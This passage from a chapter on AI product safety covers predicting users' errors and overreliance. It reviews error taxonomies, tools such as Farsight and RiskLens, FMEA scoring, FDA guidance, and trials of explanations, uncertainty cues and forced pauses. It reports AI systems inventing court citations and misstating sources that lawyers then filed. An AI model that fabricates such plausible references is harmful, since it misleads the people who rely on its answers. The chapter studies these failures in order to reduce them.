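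The chapter also adds context errors, in which the AI does what its makers intended but has wrongly assumed what the user wants at that time or place. For example, a recipe app might suggest dinners every evening to someone who works nights and is about to eat breakfast. This error is only annoying, but a context error can also lead to a use error. If the patient-summary tool assumed its readers were preparing to send patients home, it might put the discharge plan first and the allergies last, and a doctor in a hurry could stop reading before reaching the allergies.

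The chapter also sorts errors by source, including some that are easy to overlook in a step-by-step analysis. In one example, a file-storage system uses AI to rearrange folders, and a user who clicks in the top right corner out of habit opens the wrong one. In Reason's terms this is a slip, but the AI created the conditions for it by moving the folder. In another example, a smart thermostat and a smart energy meter send each other conflicting signals, and the user can't tell which is in control.

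To help teams judge risk, Google PAIR lists circumstances that make an error more likely: the user is a novice, has little time or attention, or is doing a task with few acceptable outcomes, or the system has low confidence in its answer. At least two of these apply to the night doctor, who is short of time and needs a drug that is safe for one particular patient.

The chapter calls an error that neither the user nor the system notices a "background error". An example is a false search result that the user can't recognize as false. Google PAIR says designers need not explain such errors in the interface, because users don't see them. It advises companies to look for them through a dedicated quality assurance process instead, since they may do serious damage if they go undetected for long.

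Microsoft's framework leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because it focuses the interface mainly on unnoticed mistakes. Google's advice is reasonable for a product with a limited range of outputs, such as an app that identifies plants. Microsoft's approach is better suited to chatbots, because nobody can check all their answers in advance, and the user is often the only person who will read a particular answer and so the only one who could catch a mistake in it.

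A more recent definition could help teams apply this distinction. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses a language model to sort conversations by whether the user reacted to a failure. A failure is visible if the user corrects the AI, complains or repeats the request, and invisible if the user does not catch it, in which case they may even thank the AI. A conversation can contain both, as when a user corrects a false statement but misses that the AI dropped one of their requirements. A team can go through any list of failures and mark the ones that users would probably not notice.

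Question sets have uses beyond prediction. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) found that practitioners also used the Guidebook to teach colleagues, communicate with other professions and develop their own companies' guidance. The practitioners wanted more help with the earliest phase, when a team decides what problem to solve and what to build, so that they could avoid products that fail.

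### Trying out the model with fAIlureNotes

The questions so far depend on what the team already knows about the model, and designers often know little. Moore and colleagues interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers who averaged about five years' experience with AI products. Most of the methods the interviewees used to foresee failures did not involve the model. They read about past failures, sketched the journeys of imaginary users, or had a colleague pretend to be the AI. One looked for ideas in science fiction. Others released a first version and relied on complaints to find failures.

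When the interviewers gave participants a real model to try, the participants quickly found failures specific to the product. The task was to imagine an app that teaches foreign words by naming the objects in a user's photograph. One participant, thinking of a tourist in a French café, uploaded a picture of a croissant. The model labelled it a cat because it had never learned the category "croissant". A learner who doesn't know the French word could easily believe the app.

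The program fAIlureNotes makes this kind of exploration more systematic. The designer describes a few users and situations, then uploads or generates pictures these users might take. Before running the model, the designer marks the objects the user would expect it to recognise. The program compares these expectations with the model's output and labels each object as correctly detected, wrongly labelled, missed or unnecessary. It also shows whether the model learned the object's category. Finally, the designer groups the failures and writes down how the product should handle each group.

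Moore and colleagues tested fAIlureNotes on eight designers and two product managers who had not taken part in the interviews. In a one-hour session, each participant explored the same model twice, once with fAIlureNotes and once through the model's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone can upload a picture to that page and see the result. With fAIlureNotes, all ten wrote down ideas for dealing with failures, on average 1.6 groups of failures and 1.4 remedies. None did so with the Hugging Face page, although five talked about patterns they had noticed. Participants took just under six minutes per picture with fAIlureNotes, almost a minute longer than with the Hugging Face page.

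Part of this advantage arises because fAIlureNotes has a space for notes and the Hugging Face page it was compared with does not. But unlike most aids, fAIlureNotes also requires the designer to state what the user expects before seeing what the model does. The same exercise would work with a language model. A doctor, for example, could list what a summary of a familiar record should contain, then compare the list with the model's summary. A list is much harder to check against a page of prose than against a picture, however, because a summary can mention everything on the list and still be misleading.

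### Software that suggests harms

A program can also propose entries for the list. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built one, *Farsight*, for people who make AI applications by writing prompts, many of whom have no training in thinking about risk. Of the ten Google employees who helped design it, three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing a prompt, but none of the other six did.

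Farsight works inside the tool where the developer writes the prompt. The paper's example is a teacher who writes a prompt for giving feedback on pupils' essays. Farsight converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as well as more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI. If some of the reports are close enough in meaning to the prompt, a warning symbol changes colour. Clicking on it opens a sidebar with those reports, along with possible uses of the application and a possible harm for each. A language model writes the uses and harms.

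The developer can then open a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, from each use to the people it affects, and from each person to the harms they might suffer. The language model fills in the branches on request, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. In the example, one generated harm is that pupils may feel they are not getting personal feedback. The teacher deletes another about teachers losing their jobs, then realises that checking the AI's comments could take longer than marking the essays, a harm the model had not generated.

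To test whether people learn from using Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to consider a program that detects abusive text, and were randomly assigned Farsight, a lite version without the branching diagram, or a document that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, they had another ten minutes to consider an article summariser without help.

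On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first. Those who had used the lite version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the document named 0.14 fewer. Each group had 14 people. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly in any group. The number of harms rose slightly more with the lite version, so the study gives no reason to think that the full version's diagram taught people to find more harms on their own. However, the paper's discussion describes the full version as more effective than the lite one "across all measures".

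The 28 participants who also used a second aid ended up with about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the document. This count includes harms that the language model wrote and the participant chose to keep, so it partly measures how much the software produced.

Most of these entries describe harms rather than use errors. "Students who do not use the math tutoring app may feel left behind" describes an effect on people who don't use the product at all. "If the summary is wrong, journalists' reputation might be harmed" comes closer, but the team still has to work out what the journalist does wrong, which is presumably to publish a summary without reading the article. Once the error is explicit, the team can consider why a careful journalist might make it and how the product could make it less likely. Farsight also has a "misuse" tab, but the word is meant there in the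 security sense.

AHA!, a program that Buçinca and colleagues published in 2023, takes a description of where an AI system will operate and generates examples of how the system's failures could harm different groups of people. Wang and colleagues write that it presents these harms in short stories and covers classification systems. Its developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers, so the evidence for it is expert opinion. Stories may help teams anticipate use errors better than descriptions of harm alone, because a story has to include someone doing something.

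ExploreGen (Herdel and colleagues, 2024) generates a list of possible uses of an AI technology for developers and compliance experts, sorted by the risk categories of the EU AI Act, according to *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026). The list could help a team decide which tasks to analyse and might reveal foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. However, the legal category is a poor guide to use errors, because a product like the chatbot in the bromide case would probably not count as high-risk.

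### Finding past incidents with RiskLens

A language model may suggest plausible failures that have never happened. When a team draws on past incidents instead, it has to judge whether what happened to a different product could happen to its own. Tang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed RiskLens to help with this. It contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public register of incidents and controversies involving AI, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products.

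OpenAI's GPT-4o describes every product and incident by the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application, the target users and the way people interact with the system. RiskLens then gives each pair of product and incident a relevance score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 otherwise. s measures how similar their written descriptions are. The β values are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. By default, the user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model adds an explanation of why each might be relevant, a scenario for the new product and possible mitigations.

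GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs on six criteria, and the researchers trained the weights to bring the scores close to those ratings. Among the features, a shared type of technology received the largest weight (1.178) and a shared way of interacting the smallest (0.489), while shared target users received 0.650. This ranking may suit technical failures, but it is doubtful for use errors. A tired nurse may ignore a warning from a simple alarm for much the same reasons as one from a language model, so the team could learn more from an incident with similar users in a similar situation than from one with similar software.

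Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by the similarity of the descriptions, which is roughly how Farsight finds its news reports. For 50 products not in the training data, GPT-4o judged which method's suggestion was more relevant and chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). When the researchers repeated the test on 150 products from the following twenty months, GPT-4o chose RiskLens's suggestion 128 times (85.3%).

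GPT-4o had described the products, supplied the training ratings and judged the results, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce results that GPT-4o rates highly. The researchers were aware of this problem, and one of them rated 50 of the pairs while a second checked the ratings, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings were reasonable, but both researchers had worked on the system.

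For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. But RiskLens lost the comparison for a business intelligence product. It found a complaint about the use of chat data for training, while the simpler method found a company that had used AI to refuse insurance cover to patients who reportedly still needed care. The judge preferred the insurance case because both the product and the insurance AI affected important decisions. The eight features did not include this similarity, which matters a great deal for overreliance.

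The researchers also observed 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, using RiskLens for 1.5 to 2 hours. Before and after, each drew a diagram of how they would assess the risks of a chosen product. They rated their second plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. One said their judgement had at first been "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident reports had allowed them to justify it. The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so participants might have given similar ratings after spending the same time on the problem without RiskLens.

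Participants also noticed omissions, and wanted the software to consider vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards. The researchers turned these comments into 13 more features and retrained the ranking. The new version won 91.4% of its comparisons with the simpler method. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 86.2%, because the judge's instructions now also reflected the participants' comments. The increase could come from better suggestions, the new instructions, or both.

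A library of incidents contains only those that somebody has reported, so, like the court records, it will contain more cases of overreliance than underreliance. A report may also focus on what the system did and omit what the user believed at the time, which is often what a designer most needs to know.

### What the evaluations measure

The studies of fAIlureNotes, Farsight and RiskLens measured what people wrote down, how they rated their own work, and how a language model assessed the suggestions. None followed a product to release to see which predicted errors occurred. The best-supported benefit is therefore a longer list of possible errors, but its value is uncertain. If a team adds three entries and only one of those errors later occurs, whether the additions were worthwhile depends on how serious that error is and how much work the two false alarms cause.

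The Farsight study came closest to measuring quality. Seven people with experience of responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity. Three of them scored each harm. If the scores were accurate, an unchanged average would mean that the extra harms were about as likely and as severe as the ones people had thought of before. A longer list of equally likely harms should contain more that actually occur.

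But the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For the journalist with the wrong summary, one rater chose the lowest likelihood score and another the highest. Disagreement this large could easily have hidden a real change in quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest involving people whom the application would affect. For use errors, another, more direct remedy is to wait and count how many occur.

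Greater awareness has some value even if no particular prediction improves, because a developer who has never considered harm is unlikely to test for it. But all the participants in the Farsight study worked at one company, and their last exercise came immediately after they had used the aid. Nobody knows whether they were still thinking about users a month later or under deadline pressure.

### Whether suggestions widen or narrow a team's view

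There is fairly good evidence that suggestions lead people to consider things they would otherwise have missed. At the start of the Farsight study, most participants began with what could go wrong in the model, such as an incorrect summary, as an engineer might in an FMEA. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the product and for what. One explained, "I was thinking more about people who were actually using the product". The suggestions also prompted ideas that the software had not listed. When it proposed that personnel departments might use the abusive-text detector to screen job applicants, one participant realised that the detector might wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups, which could harm a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

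Even far-fetched suggestions helped some people. Farsight sometimes suggested that fraudsters would use a mathematics tutor to explain complicated investments to their victims. Some participants found this suggestion useless, but others found it interesting. Farsight used PaLM 2 in the study, a Google model now well behind newer ones, so a current model would probably produce fewer far-fetched suggestions.

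The same results could also reflect anchoring, in which the first ideas people see limit the ones they look for next. Several Farsight users went through its categories of intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses in turn. Some of those who had the document instead, with its list of social harms, thought more about under-represented groups. Each aid seems to have directed people towards its own headings. This helps if the headings suit the product, but neither aid has a heading for users who believe a wrong answer or ignore a correct one.

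Wang and colleagues ask whether a language model might lead developers to focus on some harms and overlook others. Their study can't answer this because it counted what people added, not what they would have thought of without the suggestions. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same product, showing suggestions to only one, and comparing how many harms each group lists of kinds the model didn't suggest. Teams that consult the same model may also receive similar suggestions, and a whole industry could then miss the same errors.

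Some people resist suggestions. In the fAIlureNotes test, only one of the ten participants used the program's ideas for further pictures, and did so only once. The RiskLens participants found enough gaps for 13 new features, although the researchers had asked them for criticism. A product team that is shown a long, well-written list and not asked to criticize it may be more likely to accept it as complete, which would itself be overreliance.

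Suggesting possible harms can also discourage people. Farsight offered no remedies at the time of the study, and some participants felt anxious or overwhelmed by harms they could do nothing about. One warned that a long list could use up people's "empathy quota" on unimportant harms.

The order of work probably matters more than the choice of aid. The radiotherapy specialists in the previous section used language models only after doing two analyses of their own, and other teams can do the same on a smaller scale. Each member first lists possible errors alone, then the team goes through the questions about overreliance, and only then does it use software that suggests errors. If the team records the source of each entry, it can check after release which sources predicted errors that users made.

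## Ranking the predicted errors and choosing what to do about them

One analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant listed 290 possible failures, and few teams could address that many before a release. Teams have to decide which errors to address first, choose a mitigation for each, and check that it works. Checking is especially important for overreliance, because several obvious remedies have had little effect in trials and some have made people more likely to accept whatever the AI outputs.

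### The risk priority number

Teams that use FMEA usually rank failures by the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × probability × detectability

The team rates each factor from 1 to 10. A high rating for detectability means that the failure is hard to notice before it does harm, so a higher RPN always means a more urgent failure. Three rows of the patient-summary table might score as follows (the ratings are illustrative):

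| Use error | Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not check the summary against the record | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| Doctor takes silence about allergies to mean there are none | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Doctor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |

With these scores, the team would start with the omitted check and might never address the overdose. But the low detectability rating for the overdose assumes that a pharmacist reviews the prescription. If no pharmacist is on duty at night, the rating might be 8 instead of 3, which would raise the RPN to 216. The ranking also treats the first two errors as separate problems, although a doctor who checks the summary against the record has a good chance of finding the missing allergy. A mitigation for the first error could also reduce the second.

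### Why the multiplication does not work

The ratings are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who rates patients' improvement from 1 to 5. A patient rated 4 has improved more than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Multiplying ratings only makes sense if a 4 does represent twice as much as a 2.

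Suppose that one error has a severity rating of 4 and other ratings of 6 and 5 (RPN 120), and a second has a severity rating of 8 and other ratings of 4 and 4 (RPN 128). The second ranks as more urgent. If whoever wrote the severity scale had given the first injury a 5 instead of a 4, that injury would still be rated well below the second, but the first error's RPN would be 150 and it would rank as more urgent, although neither error had changed.

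Shebl and her co-authors also list several oddities that an engineer named Bowles had pointed out. RPNs range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 values are possible. The highest three are 1,000, 900 and 810, so equal steps in the ratings produce unequal steps in the RPN. Different errors can also share a score. Twenty-four combinations of ratings give 60, including 10, 6 and 1 (a fatal error that people always notice in time) and 1, 6 and 10 (a trivial one that nobody ever notices).

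The effect of a small change in one rating depends on the other two:

| Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN | RPN with one more point of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

Raising the severity rating by one point adds the product of the other two ratings to an error's score, so the first row gains 64 and the second gains 24. If both errors turn out to be slightly more harmful than the team thought, the common, minor one moves ahead of the rare, serious one, a change in ranking that few people would choose deliberately.

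Better arithmetic would not fix poor ratings. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' FMEA ratings for the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams usually rated severity between 5 and 7, but all the matching incidents had caused minor harm or none.

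The comparison covers only 13 incidents, and hospital staff don't report everything, so the teams' frequency estimates may have been more accurate than they appear. The researchers plausibly suggest that the teams may have rated severity by imagining the worst outcome, whereas the people filing reports had seen the actual one.

A scoring meeting can still be useful, because a nurse who rates an error 9 and a developer who rates it 2 will have to explain why. The team can use the ratings without multiplying them, for example by sorting the errors by severity, then sorting those of equal severity by probability. This uses only the order of the ratings, which is all the information they contain.

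### How the FDA uses severity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives probability even less weight. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency explains that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many use errors cannot be anticipated until somebody simulates and observes the device's use. It therefore considers the severity of the potential harm "more meaningful" for deciding which errors to design out or make less harmful.

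Under FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer goes through the users' tasks and marks the critical ones. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could cause serious harm to the patient or the user, including compromised medical care. The list grows as the design changes and the manufacturer learns more about how people use the device. This is the current edition of the guidance, and the agency planned only minor changes to it for 2026.

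The argument about probability is stronger for a new AI product than for a new syringe. People have used syringes for so long that a manufacturer can look up the common errors. The probability that a doctor will act on a model's false summary depends on how often the model is wrong and how often doctors notice, and the next update to the model may change both.

### Too many critical tasks

If a team ranks predicted errors by severity alone, almost all of them may be rated critical. All six rows of the patient-summary table have high criticality, because nearly any error on the way to a prescription could seriously injure someone. Such a ranking doesn't help a team with three weeks left decide which errors to work on first.

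Manufacturers had a similar worry about paperwork. In 2022 the FDA published draft guidance on the use-error information companies should submit when applying to sell a device. Under the draft, any new device with a critical task needed a report on validation testing, in which people try out the finished design. Lenz (2026) recalls in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that this appeared to increase the number of applications needing such data.

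An article in the trade publication MedTech Intelligence argues that a team should not dismiss a use error just because it is very unlikely, since the harm is what matters to the person who suffers it. But a company that calls a task critical does not have to make every error in it impossible. FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) acknowledges that eliminating all use-related risks may not be necessary or practical.

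The agency also responded by changing the procedure. It issued the final guidance on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing by two staff members, explains the new step. A company whose device has critical tasks now also considers how long people have used similar interfaces for the same purpose, how complex the device's interface is, and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. If the answers are reassuring, the company can send a written justification instead of test data.

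In one of the agency's examples, a new single-use lancet, which pricks the skin for a drop of blood, has critical tasks but needs no test data because it is simple and closely resembles products already on sale. In another, a company replaces the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a small touchscreen tablet. The company needs a full report with new tests because the interface is complex, the change affects critical tasks, and such devices have a history of use errors.

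The new step reintroduces probability indirectly, through evidence from past use instead of a guess on a ten-point scale. It also leaves more to judgement. Lenz expects companies and the agency to disagree about some cases, and thinks reviewers may ask for the test results anyway. The rule covers only what a company submits, so the company still has to manage the risks and keep its own records.

A software team can use the same questions to rank its critical errors. Doctors typed doses into computers long before language models existed, so hospitals know a good deal about dose-entry errors and how to catch them. Nobody has comparable experience of doctors reading machine-written summaries that may omit an allergy. The team should therefore address the allergy error first, even though both errors could kill a patient.

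A third FDA example fits AI less well. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing what the doctor sees. The FDA puts this in the lowest category, which requires only a short statement, because the change does not affect the interface, the users or the instructions. But doctors may search less carefully once the algorithm misses fewer lesions, so a change in an AI product's accuracy is a good reason to look at its error list again.

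### Design first, warnings last

Designers usually consider mitigations in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add a safeguard that blocks the error or catches it before it does harm. They rely on warnings, instructions and training only for the risks that remain. The EU AI Act uses a similar order. According to the FDA, design usually works better because instructions may not be at hand when the user needs them, and training depends on memory.

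For the allergy error, the three kinds of mitigation might be:

1. **Remove the hazard.** The software copies allergies directly from the allergy field of the patient's record, so the language model no longer writes that line and can't omit or invent anything in it.
2. **Add a safeguard.** If the field is empty, the prescription form does not accept penicillin until the doctor has entered what the patient or a relative said about allergies.
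3. **Warn.** A notice above the summary tells doctors that it may be incomplete.

The first change does not cover an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter, so the hospital still needs the second. The safeguard has the doctor type information because this error is a mistake, which a confirmation box would not catch. The notice is the cheapest of the three, which may be why nearly every chatbot has one.

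Removing the hazard is harder in a general chatbot, because a design that prevented all false answers would also prevent most useful ones. Developers can still use ordinary software instead of the model for tasks that such software does reliably, such as looking up a record, adding a column of figures or checking whether a document exists.

### Turning a row into a test

A mitigation in an error list is only a prediction that the change will help. FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft for products that combine a drug with a device, provides a useful format because each row ends with a way to check this prediction. For the allergy error, the row might look like this:

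| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether the patient has any allergies |
| Use error | The doctor takes silence in the summary to mean there are none |
| Potential harm | Severe allergic reaction |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control | The allergy line comes from the record and reads "none", "not recorded" or the name of the allergy. If it reads "not recorded", the form requires an answer from the patient or a relative. |
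| Evaluation | Doctors prescribe for invented patients with the old and the new design |

For the test, the team could ask ward doctors to treat 12 invented patients under time pressure, using each design for six of them. Some patients would have an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter, and others would have a record confirming that they have no allergies. The team would count how often doctors prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient without asking, and how often they delay treatment to ask about allergies that the record has already ruled out. The second count matters because a design that makes doctors doubt everything would only replace overreliance with underreliance. The team should decide before the test what result would be good enough.

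The draft also tells companies to consider what happens if a user repeats an error, because one that does little harm once may do more over time. This advice suits AI products. For example, a doctor who accepts a slightly exaggerated account of a patient's pain may do no harm that day, but could gradually increase the dose of a strong painkiller if this happens at every visit.

### Explanations and cited sources

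A mitigation for overreliance has to make people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones, so the test counts both kinds of rejection. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports mixed results from attempts to achieve it.

Adding explanations to an AI's advice may not help users catch its errors, even though they can then look for flaws in its reasoning. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system, with or without explanations in ordinary language. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations seem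 to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The overall score still improved, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This can happen whenever an AI is right more often than it is wrong. If it were right four times out of five, the changes in that experiment would add about three good decisions per hundred, all in cases where the AI was right. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would conclude that explanations made its tool safer, although patients whose summaries were false would be no better off.

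The same experiment tested another form of openness, in which participants saw separate advice for each type of data the AI had used instead of one combined recommendation. This backfired, and participants overrode wrong advice measurably less often.

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations did so only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that when the patient-summary tool says a patient's kidneys are healthy, it should link to the relevant line of the latest blood test, so the doctor can check the statement in seconds. A paragraph on why the model considers the kidneys healthy would give the doctor more to read and nothing to check it against.

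The evidence for cited sources is better. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources that users could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Designers can't plan for such contradictions, but they can avoid polishing the text in ways that hide them.

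However, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. A link that nobody opens may still make an answer look well supported. A team that adds sources should therefore record how often users open them, and include in its tests some links that do not support the statements beside them.

### Showing uncertainty

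Designers can also show how uncertain the model is, but the wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Their own experiment tested how detailed the information should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links and search the web before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three each saw a different kind:

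- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one uncertainty score for the entire response.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Single words:** a red background marked the words that the model was less sure of, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

People who saw the most detailed version, with marked words, agreed with the AI more often, which was the opposite of the intended effect. People who saw scores for the reasoning steps did not agree more often, but they searched the web and followed links less. The step scores and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three versions reliably improved accuracy. The researchers think this may be because the questions were so hard.

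Marking a few words in red may have made the rest look certain, and users may have assumed that the diagram had done the checking for them. Either effect would be dangerous in a patient summary, where the missing allergy has no word to mark. The scores were also imperfect. The researchers deliberately kept answers in which the model was confident and wrong, because real models produce them too.

Other experiments had better results. *PaperTrail* cites one laboratory study in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance and another in which highlighting helped users catch errors. A team can't assume a cue that worked in one product will work in its own.

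Standing disclaimers have also been tested. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people did logic puzzles and estimated quantities from pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly trusting or distrusting the AI. *PaperTrail*, apparently describing the same experiment, describes the disclaimer more favourably and notes that the other two measures often slowed users down.

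### Making people stop and think

A more forceful approach is to interrupt users. The product might prompt them for their own answer before showing the AI's, or require them to answer a question before continuing. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. They borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

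In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this on 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI first produced a plan and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, and a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

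Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a team that chose its mitigation based on which one users liked would have picked the less effective one.

The result applies well to the patient-summary tool because the allergy error depends on a hidden assumption. Before the first prescription for a new patient, the tool could prompt the doctor to name documents the summary might not include. But a prompt that makes people think at first may become routine by the hundredth time, and an experiment with a few tasks can't measure this.

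Forced pauses also fail in some settings. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three different interruptions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Interruptions can also annoy users. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and co-workers in which the interruptions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. Users will probably switch off a frustrating feature or move to another product if they can.

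In these trials, mitigations did better when they made a particular statement quick to check or directed the user to a particular assumption than when they signalled doubt in general. None worked everywhere, so a team that copies one from the literature still has to test it on its own users, with both correct and incorrect answers.

### Invented court citations

Lawyers' use of citations invented by AI provides a long test of warnings outside the laboratory. The error has been well known since June 2023, when newspapers around the world reported that a federal judge in Manhattan had imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts have issued orders about the use of AI, professional bodies have published formal opinions, and courses have been available to lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center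 for Internet and Society, observes that the problem has persisted despite these measures.

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases worldwide in Charlotin's database as of 23 November 2026. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. Another 885 American entries involve people representing themselves, who may never have seen the warnings addressed to lawyers.

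The numbers don't prove that warnings are useless, because there might have been many more cases without them. Charlotin does not think there are that many, "all things considered". But warnings weren't enough, even for people with good reason to heed them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing contained quotations that did not exist. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules for using the technology and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

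A general warning is easy to discount when a specific piece of text looks right. The lawyer knows that AI sometimes invents cases but has no particular reason to doubt this one, and looking up every citation takes time that the tool was supposed to save. The trials of disclaimers also suggest that people may know about a risk and still misjudge the answer in front of them.

The count has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. He attributes most of it to better AI models and tools, and calls invented citations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, changes to the product reduced the count within a year, after three years of warnings had failed to do so. That would fit the usual order of mitigations,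 which puts product changes ahead of warnings.

Better tools have not eliminated the hazard. Many legal research products look up real documents before they answer, which should make them less likely to invent material. But a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found false or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of such products' answers. As a further safeguard, software can look up each citation in a database of court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation.

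Such a check can expose a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but not a lawyer's inaccurate description of a real one. The remaining errors are increasingly inaccurate descriptions. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The lawyer in Brinsa's account had cited real cases. When he learned that his quotations were false, he removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate description in place.

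A team that adds an automatic citation check to a legal research tool should therefore add a row to its error list for lawyers who see that a case exists and assume its summary is correct. The mitigation might be a link to the exact passage, and the test would include real cases with false summaries.

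## How predicted errors compare with the errors people make

A team can check its list of predicted errors against the errors users later make. Researchers have made this comparison for a vending machine, ticket machines, an airliner's cockpit and the hospital use of two antibiotics. Structured methods did better than unaided judgement in the one experiment that compared them directly. But analysts working alone missed many errors, and two hospital teams analysing the same process produced very different lists. All these products and processes are far more limited than an AI assistant.

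### Hits, misses and false alarms

A predicted error that occurs is a hit, and one that does not occur is a false alarm. An error that occurs although nobody predicted it is a miss. A correct rejection is a possible error that the analyst did not predict and nobody made.

Counting only the hits would reward an analyst for writing down everything imaginable. Researchers therefore combine all four counts in a sensitivity index. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, give the formula as:

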